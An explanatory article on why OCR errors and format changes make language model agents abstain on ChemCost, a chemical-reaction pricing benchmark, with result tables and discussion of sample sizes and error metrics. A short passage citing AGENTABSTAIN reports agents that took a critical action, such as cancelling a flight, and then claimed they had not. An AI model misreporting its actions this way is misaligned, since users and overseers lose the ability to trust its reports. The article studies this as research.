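# How Format Changes and OCR Errors Affect Language Model Agents, and Why They Lead to Abstention

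## What are input corruption and abstention in a language model agent?

A language model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a database search or a calculator, before it answers. The information it receives often contains errors or differs in form from the original. For example, someone may have retyped a table as a paragraph, a scanner may have turned one letter into another, or a supplier may use its own name for a product. Input corruption is a loose name for all such changes. An agent that receives a corrupted input may give a wrong answer, or it may abstain, which means the task ends with no usable answer.

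Abstention can account for a large part of the drop in an agent's performance when its input is corrupted. *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026) introduces ChemCost, a test in which agents read descriptions of chemical reactions and work out what the ingredients would cost. The researchers changed how the descriptions looked but kept the reactions and the correct costs the same. Across five agents running on models then at or near the frontier (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-Plus), the share of tasks left unanswered rose by an average of 26.3 percentage points. The same changes made trained chemists somewhat less accurate, so the altered descriptions were harder for people too. Still, it is not obvious why so many runs ended without an answer.

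### An agent at work

An agent might be asked for the total price of an order of iodomethane, triethylamine and sodium carbonate. The language model only produces text, so an ordinary program scans that text for requests in a set form, such as `search("iodomethane")`, runs them and adds the results to what the model reads next. Each request is a tool call. The agent searches for iodomethane, gets back an identifier and requests the price for that identifier. It does the same for the other two chemicals, then calls a calculator to add the three prices. After these seven tool calls, it writes its final response.

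Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave this cycle its usual form and its name, a blend of "reasoning" and "acting". In a ReAct loop the model produces a thought, then an action, and then reads an observation, which is whatever the tool returned. A thought might be a plan, or a remark that the last search found nothing. It has no effect outside the model, but it joins the record that the model reads from then on. In the paper's notation, the agent at step $t$ has a context

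$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

the observations and actions so far. A thought $\hat{a}_t$ extends this to $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, with no new observation. For damaged input the important thing is that the record accumulates. A search that fails at step two is normally still in the context at step nine, along with whatever the model concluded from it.

Nothing in the loop guarantees that it will end, so developers set a step limit. Yao and colleagues stopped their agent after seven steps on one set of questions and five on another, because they found that more steps did not help. ChemCost allows 40 steps. Commercial toolkits also support such limits. According to Anthropic's documentation, a run that reaches its turn limit ends with an error label and no final response, and OpenAI's toolkit raises an exception named `MaxTurnsExceeded`. With a limit of seven turns and one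 tool call per turn, the purchasing agent would add up its three prices correctly but reach the limit before it could report the total.

Now suppose the order came through a scanner, and "Iodomethane" came out with a lowercase L in place of the capital i, as "lodomethane". The two letters are hard to tell apart in many typefaces, and a chemist would probably correct the word without noticing, since no compound has that name. But a computer stores the letters as different characters, so an exact search for "lodomethane" won't match "Iodomethane".

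Real chemical databases differ in how strictly they match names. IUPAC's *Accessing PubChem through PUG-REST*, a tutorial on a large public database of chemicals, shows that PubChem matches the whole name by default and part of a name on request. NIST's *Search for Species Data by Chemical Name*, a lookup page run by the US standards institute, ignores capitals and spaces and accepts an asterisk in place of unknown characters. Ignoring capitals doesn't help when a capital I has been misread as a small l, because the lowercase form of I is i. The pattern `*odomethane` matches the correct name, iodomethane, but the agent has to suspect the first letter before it can think of replacing it. The pattern also matches diiodomethane, a different compound.

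Looser matching can also introduce errors. A PubChem search for the exact name "Aleve", a painkiller, returns three related compounds. A partial search returns seven, one of which is a decongestant, so the agent has to choose among them and may choose wrongly.

Failed lookups may not explain the whole ChemCost result. The paper names broken exact matching as a danger but does not report how many searches failed for this reason. Its prompt also describes the search tool as returning "candidate" identities, which leaves open how much misspelling the tool tolerates. Older evidence shows that a failed search can derail an agent. Yao and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs by hand and attributed 23 percent of the failures to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. This happened even though their search tool suggested five similar page titles when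 it found no match. They used PaLM, a Google model from 2022, so the figure should not carry over to current models, but the mechanism is still relevant.

### Five kinds of change

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of text into characters that a computer can search and edit. *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, to include recognizing tables, formulas and charts and restoring the reading order, such as deciding which of two columns comes first or rejoining a paragraph split by a page break. OCR can therefore misread characters or put correctly read text in the wrong place. The character error rate, the usual measure of misread characters, is the number of edits needed to correct the text, relative to its length.

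OCR is only one source of trouble. For an agent like the one above, it helps to separate five kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Layout change | Name, role and amount in separate fields | The same words and numbers in a paragraph |
| Character corruption | CH3I | CH3l, ending in a lowercase L |
| Renamed entity | Triethylamine | TEA |
| Re-expressed quantity | 0.05 equivalents | 5 mol% |
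| Missing field | Molecular weight given | Molecular weight left out |

(An equivalent is an amount relative to the limiting reagent, the ingredient that runs out first. To convert, one divides the molar percentage by 100.)

A change is label-preserving if it does not alter the correct answer, called the label. All five kinds can meet this condition. In ChemCost they meet it by design, because the team keeps the correct cost of each reaction the same across every altered version. In *AgentDiff*, a study of how agents react to rewritten questions, Zhang and Guo (2026) checked the altered text itself. When they paraphrased a question, they had a second language model judge whether the old and new versions had the same correct answer. When they changed the layout, they used a program to confirm that every number, currency sign, unit and question word was still there.

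These two approaches are not equivalent, because an altered input may no longer determine the answer even if the answer sheet stays the same. For example, ChemCost changes a quantity to "a few drops", from which nobody can calculate an exact mass. Another example is the abbreviation TEA, which can stand for triethylamine or triethanolamine, two chemicals with different weights and prices. A missing molecular weight is less serious, since the agent can recompute it from the structure. So some label-preserving changes only make the answer harder to reach, while others remove information the agent needs. ChemCost's designers describe the altered quantities partly as a test of whether agents abstain when the information is truly gone, but the accuracy score counts every abstention as a miss.

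"Format noise" is the most confusing of these terms because research groups use it for different things. In ChemCost it includes both layout changes and character corruption, covering running prose in place of fields, OCR-like character errors, damaged Unicode (the standard that gives every character a number) and layouts that mix narrative with tables. Zhang and Guo's "format" edits change only the layout, by breaking the text into bullets or lines and putting the question on its own line, with all the numbers intact. Zhang and colleagues' "formatting noise" consists of stray white space, bold and italic commands, and tables written in one markup language instead of another. They put misread characters in a separate category, "semantic noise". Two experiments may therefore be consistent even if "format" does great harm in one and almost none in the other. The 26.3-point rise alone can't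 be attributed specifically to layout or to character errors, because ChemCost's format noise includes both.

### Ways of giving no answer

The word "abstention" has a similar problem. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define it as the refusal to answer a query, and they include expressions of uncertainty and refusals over potential harm. They say a system should abstain if the question has no answer, if the model has too little confidence in its response, or if the question or response conflicts with human values. This assumes that the system makes something like a decision, but ChemCost's abstention rate counts every task where the evaluation program finds no valid positive number in the final response, whatever the cause. This measure is broader than the survey's definition because it includes crashes, and narrower because it excludes responses that express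 doubt but still contain a price.

A run can reach that outcome in several ways. Faced with "lodomethane", the purchasing agent might reply that it cannot identify the item and so cannot price the order, which is an explicit refusal. It might ask whether the buyer meant iodomethane, which is a request for clarification. It might try one spelling after another until it reaches the step limit, which is budget exhaustion. Or the run might stop early, with two prices and no total, or with an empty reply. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for developers, describes empty replies that typically come just after a tool result, when the model has treated its turn as complete. In ChemCost, "active non-completion" means a run that ends without a valid answer and is neither an explicit refusal nor a case of budget exhaustion.

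Refusing and asking are decisions, at least in the sense that the agent's last message tells the user the state of the task, whereas running out of steps and crashing are not. ChemCost's instructions make this distinction harder to apply. The prompt forbids clarifying questions, so an agent that asks one gets the same result as an agent that breaks down. The prompt also tells the agent to return "null" in place of a price if it cannot complete the estimate, so an agent that does this has followed its instructions and declined to guess. The paper gives no rule for whether a bare null counts as explicit refusal or active non-completion, and some of what it labels non-completion may be a choice.

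*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines abstention much more narrowly, accepting only an explicit refusal or a request for clarification at the end of the run. The study tested 17 models on tasks that an agent should not carry out as given, for instance because two records contradicted each other. In 17.8 percent of those runs, the agent held back from the critical action but did not tell the user that it was declining. The paper calls this implicit abstention and counts it as a failure. In another 2.6 percent, the agent took the critical action and then claimed that it had not. For example, some models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. ChemCost has no equivalent of this last case, because its tools only look things up and calculate.

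*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives a still more demanding definition. In informed abstention, the agent's next tool call is blocked while it states what is missing and then asks a question, runs a single limited check or hands over to a person. The task stays open throughout. For "lodomethane", the agent might search once for "iodomethane", then either carry on or ask the buyer. This definition seems the most useful for someone building a purchasing system, but it is of little use for interpreting ChemCost's results because the test allows neither a question nor a handover.

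Scores tend to hide all these differences. ChemCost's accuracy figures count a missing answer as a failure, just like a wrong price, although the paper reports the abstention rate separately. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a starker case, in which graders for web-browsing agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card number. They also cite a finding of the opposite error, in which a trivial agent that always returns an empty response scores 38 percent on τ-bench, a well-known test of tool use.

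Abstaining because an input is unreadable differs from refusing a harmful request, although the survey by Wen and colleagues groups the two together. A model that declines to help with a weapon may understand the request perfectly well, whereas the purchasing agent declines because it cannot tell what the request is. Some systems record the two separately. When safety classifiers block a response, Anthropic's interface returns the stop reason `refusal` and identifies the policy category, but a message explaining that a chemical's name is unreadable would normally carry `end_turn`, like any finished reply. ChemCost does not separate its explicit refusals by reason, and because the requests involve chemicals, some could conceivably be safety refusals. Still, the clean and altered versions describe the same reactions, so an objection to the chemistry itself should appear in both.

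## Which changes reduce accuracy, and which make agents abstain?

Of ChemCost's four kinds of alteration, only format noise clearly reduced the agents' accuracy, and it also increased abstention by far the most. New names, re-expressed quantities and missing fields each lowered average accuracy by less than two percentage points.

CTA@10 (cost tolerance accuracy) measures accuracy as the share of all tasks in which the agent's cost per gram of product came within 10 percent of the correct cost. A missing answer counts as a failure. The table gives the scores from *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* for the five frontier agents and a reference group of three trained chemists. The last column gives the scores with all four alterations applied at once.

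| CTA@10 (%) | Clean | Names | Quantities | Missing fields | Format | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.0 | 38.3 | 37.0 | 34.6 | 22.2 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 34.6 | 30.9 | 34.6 | 32.1 | 18.5 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | 24.7 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 22.2 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.7 | 21.0 | 29.6 | 25.9 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.3 | 23.5 | 16.1 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 12.3 |
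| Mean of the five agents | 29.1 | 27.4 | 28.2 | 27.4 | 15.5 | 15.1 |
| Trained chemists | 57.0 | 55.3 | 55.0 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 36.6 |

Format noise reduced every agent's score by 40 to 54 percent from its clean score. Adding the other three alterations lowered scores by only another half point on average, and two agents scored slightly higher with all four than with format noise alone. Format noise had probably already caused most of the failures that the other alterations would have caused.

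Some models differed from the averages. Altered quantities lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by about eight points. They had the same effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model outside the group of five, which fell from 21.8 to 13.8 percent. Format noise was still the worst single change for Gemini, reducing its accuracy to 10.3 percent. Kimi K2.5 gained five points with altered quantities, most likely by chance. The study also included three models specialized in chemistry, but they scored 1.2 percent or less on clean inputs, so their accuracy could hardly fall.

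A finer breakdown in the same paper partly separates the harm done by layout from the harm done by misread characters. It compares CTA@25, which allows an error of 25 percent, with precision, the share of the ingredients listed by an agent that belong to the reaction. Precision stayed between 77 and 93 percent even where CTA@25 fell to 21 percent. The ratio of CTA@25 to precision was 0.64 when the researchers wrote quantities as mol%, and 0.26 when they combined running prose with OCR-like errors. So the agents could often still identify chemicals in the garbled text but failed to work out a price from them. However, these ratios compare prose containing OCR errors with a change of units, and isolating the effect of the errors would require comparing prose with and without them.

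The breakdown may also come from different runs than the main results. In the breakdown, recall, the share of the correct ingredients that the agents listed, is 49 percent for prose with OCR errors, but in the main results the five agents' recall under format noise is between 7 and 28 percent.

### Trained chemists on the same inputs

The chemists had graduate degrees and laboratory experience. They used the same descriptions, supplier database and purchasing rules as the agents, and had no time limit. They could look up names in public references but could not consult a language model. They priced only 57.0 percent of the clean reactions to within 10 percent, and 66.9 percent to within 25 percent, so the task is hard even for experts.

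Missing fields reduced the chemists' accuracy most, by 13.7 points, compared with 10.3 for format noise and about two each for changes to names and quantities. Format noise hurt the agents most. The paper doesn't test why, but the agents' search tool may explain the difference, because it returns a molecular weight with each candidate chemical. If the missing field is a molecular weight, the agent recovers it in a step it has to take anyway, while a chemist has to notice the gap and look up the value.

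The difference between chemists and agents is smaller in percentage points than as a share of their original scores. GPT-5 lost 11.1 points to format noise, only slightly more than the chemists did. But the chemists started from a much higher score and kept 82 percent of it, while the agents kept 53 percent on average. With all four alterations combined, the chemists' accuracy fell to 36.6 percent, about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro's on clean inputs.

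The human figures call for some caution. The research team recruited the chemists internally and counted their work as a contribution to authorship. One chemist handled every version of a given reaction, which keeps differences in skill from distorting the comparison. But a chemist who has already priced the clean version may remember it when pricing the garbled one, and the protocol doesn't specify the order of the versions. Agents start each run with no memory of earlier ones. The chemists' losses may therefore understate how much the noise would hurt the performance of someone seeing a reaction for the first time.

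### Unanswered tasks

The next table shows how often each agent gave no usable answer. Its last two columns give estimates, explained below, of how often the agent was right when it did answer.

| | Abstention, clean (%) | Abstention, format noise (%) | Rise (points) | Accuracy when answering, clean (%) | Accuracy when answering, format noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.4 | 29.8 | 22.4 | about 40 | about 32 |
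| Qwen3.5-Plus | 27.3 | 53.7 | 26.4 | about 48 | about 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.9 | 57.0 | 28.1 | about 34 | about 26 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.5 | 69.4 | 33.9 | about 38 | about 40 |
| GPT-5 | 54.5 | 75.2 | 20.7 | about 54 | about 55 |

No other single alteration raised abstention by more than 6 points, against the average of 26.3 for format noise.

Even with clean input, the five agents left an average of 31 percent of tasks unanswered, and GPT-5 left more than half. Format noise nearly doubled the average rate, but GPT-5's clean rate was already almost three-quarters of its rate under noise. Misread characters can explain only the increase over the clean rate. The runs also ended in different ways depending on the agent, from refusals to exhausted step limits.

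High abstention did not always go with low accuracy. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had the same clean CTA@10, 24.7 percent, but GPT-5 answered far fewer tasks, so its answers must have been right more often. Dividing CTA@10 by coverage, the share of tasks answered, gives an estimate of how often a model's answers are right, called selective accuracy. GPT-5 answered 45.5 percent of the clean tasks, so its selective accuracy was 54 percent. Under format noise, its coverage fell to 24.8 percent and its CTA@10 to 13.6 percent, which gives a selective accuracy of 55 percent.

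The same arithmetic splits each agent's lost accuracy into two parts. If $A$ is CTA@10, $C$ is coverage and $S$ is selective accuracy, then $A = C \times S$, and the loss from clean input (0) to format noise (1) is

$$A_0 - A_1 = S_0\,(C_0 - C_1) + C_1\,(S_0 - S_1).$$

The first term is the accuracy an agent would have lost by answering fewer tasks at the same success rate, and the second is the loss from worse answers. Qwen3.5-Plus fell 16.1 points, with 12.6 from the first term and 3.5 from the second. For GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, the first term accounts for the entire loss. By this estimate, answering fewer tasks accounts for about four-fifths of the loss across all five agents, or about three-quarters if one values the missing answers at the success rate under noise instead of the clean success rate.

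By abstaining, the agents also lost many tasks that they had priced correctly from the clean descriptions. If they had withheld only wrong answers, CTA@10 would have held steady and selective accuracy would have risen. Although selective accuracy was stable, the noise may still have made the agents less accurate on the tasks they answered, since those may have been the easier ones.

Forcing agents to answer instead of abstaining would probably not have improved accuracy much, at least if they had to guess from memory. On clean inputs without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-Plus came within 10 percent of the correct cost in at most 4.1 percent of tasks.

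### How many reactions lie behind the percentages?

The paper describes ChemCost's 1,427 usable reactions as the ones in its main experiments, but the reported percentages suggest that the agents' scores come from far fewer. This is inferred from the arithmetic, though the pattern is hard to explain otherwise.

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced this method and used it to find errors in psychology papers. An average of whole numbers can take only certain values, and the gaps between them are wider for smaller samples. An agent that attempts 121 tasks can leave 9 unanswered (7.4 percent) or 10 (8.3 percent), but no rate between them is possible. All ten abstention rates in the table above correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 121. For example, GPT-5's rates of 54.5 and 75.2 percent correspond to 66 and 91 tasks.

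With 1,427 tasks, almost any percentage with one decimal place is possible, so no single percentage can rule out that total. But only about one in eight such percentages matches a whole number of tasks out of 121, so ten matches in a row would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

The accuracy scores suggest a different sample size, 81, which fits 28 of the 30 CTA@10 scores for the five agents. Both exceptions are scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and may be errors. One is its clean score, which the paper gives as 24.3 percent in one table and 24.7 percent in another, and 24.7 fits. The other, 16.1 percent, could come from rounding 13 out of 81 twice, first to 16.05 and then to 16.1, when rounding once gives 16.0.

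The chemists' working time also suggests that they did not evaluate the full set. They spent about 30 hours in total, which would have left less than 13 seconds per estimate for 1,427 reactions in six versions. Their clean scores are consistent with a set of 121 reactions, but their scores under noise are not consistent with either 121 or 81. The clean and noisy human scores may therefore come from different sets of reactions, even though the protocol describes the same assignment across conditions.

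This makes the estimates of selective accuracy unreliable, because they divide a score that seems to come from 81 reactions by a coverage rate that seems to come from 121. If the 81 are part of the 121, DeepSeek V4 Pro's selective accuracy on them could be anywhere from 37 to 42 percent on clean inputs and from 22 to 40 percent under format noise, depending on how many of its unanswered tasks are among the 81. These ranges overlap, so its apparent drop from 40 to 32 percent may not be real. The estimates give a rough idea of how much of the drop in score comes from unanswered tasks, but they are too imprecise to support conclusions from differences of a few points between agents.

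Small samples also make small differences in accuracy hard to interpret. New names lowered Qwen3.5-Plus's accuracy from 34.6 to 30.9 percent, a difference of three reactions, and raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's by a single reaction.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas for this uncertainty. The standard error of a share $p$ among $n$ tasks is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The standard error of a difference between two shares is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin of a 95 percent confidence interval. With 121 tasks, Qwen3.5-Plus's 26-point rise in abstention has a margin of about 12 points, so the true rise could be from 14 to 38 points. A six-point rise has about the same margin, so the true change could easily be zero.

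That calculation treats the clean and noisy runs as unrelated samples. If they cover the same reactions, a paired comparison of each reaction's two results would normally be more precise, but it requires results for individual reactions. At best, if no reaction went from unanswered to answered, it would narrow Qwen's margin from 12 points to 8. The individual results matter more for a six-point rise, which is about seven reactions. If seven reactions went from answered to unanswered and none went the other way, that would be decent evidence of a small effect. If seventeen became unanswered and ten became answered, the rise could well be due to chance.

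Averaging over the five agents narrows the margins too, though by less than five independent experiments would, because the agents seem to have worked on the same reactions. The unpaired margin for the average is between 5 and 12 points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formulas tend to give margins that are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. The effect of format noise on abstention is large enough to remain clear even with wider margins, particularly since all five agents show a rise of more than 20 points. The effects of the other three alterations are not large enough, and ranking them against each other would be a mistake.

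The whole-number pattern suggests that each agent attempted each reaction once per condition, so more runs would help. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers lets a controlled experiment detect differences several times smaller than it otherwise could.

### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced those in the experiment. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8-Max in August, as Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports. No published study appears to have repeated the ChemCost experiment on current models. In the study closest in subject, *ChemDIRT*, Inae, Gunn and colleagues (2026) found that language models' performance on chemistry tasks varies with the wording of the instructions and the notation for molecules, but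 they did not repeat ChemCost's pricing task.

The nearest evidence for newer agents comes from *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), which ran ten models on original and altered versions of 25 tasks from each of two existing tests. One test covers professional work in banking, consulting and law, and the other covers work with software tools. The alterations removed necessary information, added irrelevant material or inserted errors, none of which is format noise in ChemCost's sense. All ten models scored lower on the altered versions of both tests, with average losses of 22 and 26 percent of the original score.

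Some of the newer models lost little. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6 percent on the professional tasks, while Qwen3.8-Max fell from 64.0 to 36.4 percent. Across the ten models, more capable ones tended to lose less, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which appears in both studies, lost 4 percent of its clean score on one test and 25 percent on the other, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the task even for a single model.

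Xu and colleagues also read 30 failed runs by a smaller model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on tasks it had completed with clean input. The model rarely checked the altered information and often carried the errors into later steps.

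## What do OCR errors destroy, and what can a reader recover?

Some OCR errors barely affect a text's readability, while others permanently remove a fact, and a reader can't tell which has happened by counting the wrong characters. A chemist can read "lodomethane" as iodomethane, but if an OCR program turns 3 grams into 8 grams, the sentence still reads normally and the correct mass is lost. An agent's options for handling the OCR-like errors in ChemCost therefore depend on the kind of error.

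### Damage on the page

The most familiar errors swap characters that look alike, such as I and l, O and 0, or the pair rn and the letter m. Old typefaces add more lookalikes, such as the long s (ſ), which resembles an f. OCR programs also drop characters, add stray ones and lose the spaces between words. *MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari et al., 2025) gives a German sentence in which an L replaces the T at the start of "Tagsatzungsgesandtschaft" (a parliamentary delegation) and a single missing space damages two words by turning "und von" into "undvon".

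Losing subscripts and superscripts can also change chemical formulas and numbers. Flattening H₂O to H2O is harmless, since chemists often type it that way, but flattening 10⁵ gives 105. If a program misses the subscript entirely, CO₂ becomes CO, a different gas.

OCR can read every character in a table correctly and still lose track of which values belong together. Suppose a program reads a price list one column at a time, first all the names and then all the prices. If one price is missing, every later price moves up a row and attaches to the wrong product. Image degradation is another problem for structured content. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) tested systems on degraded images and found that every one coped worse with visually structured content than with the rest of the material.

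### From characters to tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and a language model receives these instead of letters. A common word is usually one token, but a single typing error can split it into several. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of tokenizers, gives the example of "doctor", which is one token for GPT-4o, while "doctro" becomes "doct" and "ro". Llama 3.2's tokenizer cuts the misspelling into "do", "ct" and "ro". The misspelling keeps all the letters, but the model has to recover the word from fragments that also occur in other words.

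*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) isolates this effect in embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers trained three models that use ordinary tokens and, by the same recipe, one that uses single characters. When characters in the input were corrupted, the character-based model kept 70 percent of its score on a test of sentence similarity, while the others kept 49 to 55 percent. When words were corrupted instead, all four kept 85 to 90 percent. Tokens therefore seem to cause much of the harm, at least in models of this kind, but a frontier agent may be affected quite differently. A misspelling may also change less in a rare name such as "triethylamine", which is probably split into several tokens even when spelled correctly.

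Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, suspected the same cause when they gave three models exam questions containing errors. At a similar word error rate, OCR errors lowered the scores more than speech-recognition errors did, and the latter tend to leave whole words intact. The models (ChatGPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B) are long out of date. Wang and colleagues also suggest that training data contains little OCR damage, which would explain the result equally well.

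### Counting errors and weighing them

As a formula, the character error rate (CER) is

$$\mathrm{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions in the shortest set of edits that corrects the text, and $N$ is the number of characters in the correct text. "Iodomethane" has 11 characters and "lodomethane" differs from it in one, so the CER is 1/11, or 9.1 percent. If "sodium carbonate" comes out as "sodiurn carbonate", one substitution and one insertion over 16 characters give 12.5 percent.

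Character error rate counts every edit equally. In a description of 1,000 characters, a lowercase l for the capital I in "Iodomethane" and an 8 in place of a 3 each add 0.1 percentage points, although only the wrong digit changes the order.

Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, start from a similar pair. One OCR program writes "strategicallv" for "strategically", which any reader can repair. Another misreads AGFD, an agency's initials, as ACFD, and so silently names a different body. Their metric, semCER, keeps the form of CER but gives each edit $i$ a severity $s_i$ between 0 and 1:

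$$\mathrm{semCER} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i$$

If every severity were 1, this would be the ordinary CER. The severities come from a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which reads the correct line and the OCR output with the edit marked, then rates the damage on a five-level scale. The examples below are from Nguyen and Zang's instructions to the model.

| Level | Severity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
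| 0 | 0 | Only the surface changes | "3pm" becomes "3pM" |
| 1 | 0.25 | An obvious error that the context repairs | "improving" becomes "imbroving" |
| 2 | 0.5 | A real word that fits oddly | "turn left" becomes "turn lift" |
| 3 | 0.75 | A visible error with no way back to the original | "13th floor" becomes "23th floor" |
| 4 | 1 | A normal-looking text that is false | "born in 1999" becomes "born in 1989" |

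Nguyen and Zang don't simply take the level that the model finds most likely. They average over the probabilities $p_k$ that it assigns to the five levels:

$$s_i = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \frac{k}{4}\, p_k$$

An edit with a probability of 0.8 for level 1 and 0.2 for level 2 gets a severity of 0.30. In one line from the paper, six edits over 35 characters give a CER of 17.1 percent, but their severities add up to 1.90, which gives a semCER of 5.4 percent.

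An OCR error's severity rating depends heavily on the rest of the line. Replacing a y with a v has an average severity of 0.59 across the data, but for "strategicallv" the model's rating was 0.25 and the human readers' was 0.20.

The main test used about 175 pairs of transcriptions per language that CER and semCER had ranked in opposite order, and asked readers which of the two was better. SemCER matched the readers' majority choice on 71 percent of the English pairs and 78 percent of the Chinese ones. Normalized CER, a stronger baseline that ignores case, spaces and punctuation, matched it on 58 and 60 percent. In Vietnamese the two did about equally well. When readers rated whole transcriptions, normalized CER matched their ratings at least as well as semCER did, so severity is mainly useful for finding the errors that matter.

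It's less clear that these ratings would predict trouble for an agent. The readers had learned the same five levels as the model, so the test shows only that the model applies the scale much as people do. Nguyen and Zang also left out records containing only numbers and text dense with formulas, and a chemical order is full of both. Normalized CER is even worse for such text because it ignores punctuation and case, so it counts no error when 2.5 becomes 25 or when CO (carbon monoxide) becomes Co (cobalt).

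### Visible and invisible damage

For a reader, it matters whether the damage is visible and, if so, whether the surrounding information is enough to repair it. The table sorts some possible errors by these two criteria. The part number in it is invented and belongs to a catalogue whose numbers all have six digits.

| Correct text | Visible and repairable | Visible but not repairable | Invisible |
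|---|---|---|---|
| FeCl3 | FeC13 | FeCl | FeCl2 |
| 2.5 g | 2,5 g | 2 5 g | 25 g |
| 104782 | 1O4782 | 10478 | 104732 |

A chemist will read FeC13 as iron(III) chloride with a 1 in place of the letter l, because thirteen carbon atoms to one of iron makes no sense. FeCl has lost its digit, and since iron has two common chlorides, the formula alone doesn't determine which one the buyer wanted. FeCl2 doesn't look wrong, because it is the other chloride, a real product with its own price. On Nguyen and Zang's scale, these three errors would be at about levels 1, 3 and 4.

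Extra information in the text can make an invisible error repairable. Suppose the entry for FeCl2 also gives a molecular weight of 162.2, which is the weight of FeCl3. The reader can then see the error and correct it. Similarly, "25 g" of triethylamine looks wrong next to "24.7 mmol", because 24.7 mmol weighs 2.5 grams. So a missing field could hide an error that the reader would otherwise be able to repair. ChemCost is a poor test of this, because its search tool supplies molecular weights even when the text omits them.

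Some identifiers have a built-in check. The CAS number, a registry number for chemicals, ends in a digit calculated from the others. One multiplies the other digits, from right to left, by 1, 2, 3 and so on, adds the products and keeps the last digit of the sum. Iodomethane is 74-88-4, and

$$8\times1 + 8\times2 + 4\times3 + 7\times4 = 64,$$

which ends in 4, as it should. If OCR produces 74-83-4, the sum is 59 and the check fails. The error is visible, but the reader can't tell whether the 3 should be an 8 or the final 4 should be a 9, which would make the chemical bromomethane (74-83-9). And if the program misreads the other 8, giving 74-38-4, the sum is 54 and the false number passes.

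An exact search tends to fail on the milder errors and return a result for the more serious ones. It finds nothing for FeC13, which any chemist could correct to FeCl3, but for FeCl2 it returns the price of the wrong compound. An agent may therefore abstain over an error it could have repaired, and it will normally give a wrong answer when nothing in the text reveals the error.

### Reading damaged text without tools

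Language models tolerate a good deal of OCR noise when they only have to read. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (Greif, Griesshaber and Greif, 2025) tested how well Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now well behind the frontier, extract names, occupations and addresses from thirty pages of old German city directories. Each model worked from a perfect transcription and from the output of a conventional OCR program with a character error rate of about 4 percent. With the OCR text, the share of correct entries fell from 89.3 to 88.6 percent for Gemini and from 91.0 to 87.6 percent for GPT-4o. Thirty pages is a small sample, and *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) notes that controlled tests of extraction from OCR text are still limited.

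Those scores also allow for small differences in spelling. Under strict matching, GPT-4o's accuracy on surnames fell from 94.2 to 83.9 percent, and Gemini's from 94.9 to 91.3 percent. When Gemini read one directory directly from the images, two people named Düntzer, listed one after the other, became Dünger and Dünker. Such errors would hardly affect a count of the town's tradesmen, but anyone looking for the Düntzer family would not find them.

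Piryani and colleagues found a similar split when they asked six models questions about historical texts, using both raw and corrected OCR text. The models, also old, came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mixtral families. On the French texts, which had an average CER of about 5 percent, Gemma 2 27B's BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to the correct one, fell only slightly, from 76.5 to 75.4. But its score for including the correct answer word for word fell from 52.6 to 42.1.

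The actual harm from OCR errors probably lies between the estimates from these two measures. BERTScore responds weakly to small errors such as a changed figure, as Nguyen and Zang point out, so it can miss the mistakes that matter. The word-for-word score overstates the harm when it fails an answer for copying a harmless misspelling from the page, such as "Bürgermeistet" for "Bürgermeister" (mayor). In English and French, substituted characters did more harm than missing or added ones. The German results are best ignored, since human checkers rated the correctness of the German answers at 1.6 out of 5.

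More recent evidence also suggests that OCR errors damage names especially badly. Moore and Lauren (2026), in *Syllable- and Word-Level Evaluation of Tibetan OCR*, ran the output of nine OCR systems through several language tasks and compared the results with those from the correct text. On one handwritten script, the two best systems had a CER of about 2.4 percent. Their grammatical labels scored about 0.89 for agreement with those from the correct text, where 1 is perfect, but the names of people, places, organizations and works scored only about 0.6. Different programs labeled the grammar and the names, which may account for part of the gap. CER was also a poor guide to how many names would survive. One system kept slightly more names on a different script, even though its CER there was twice as high.

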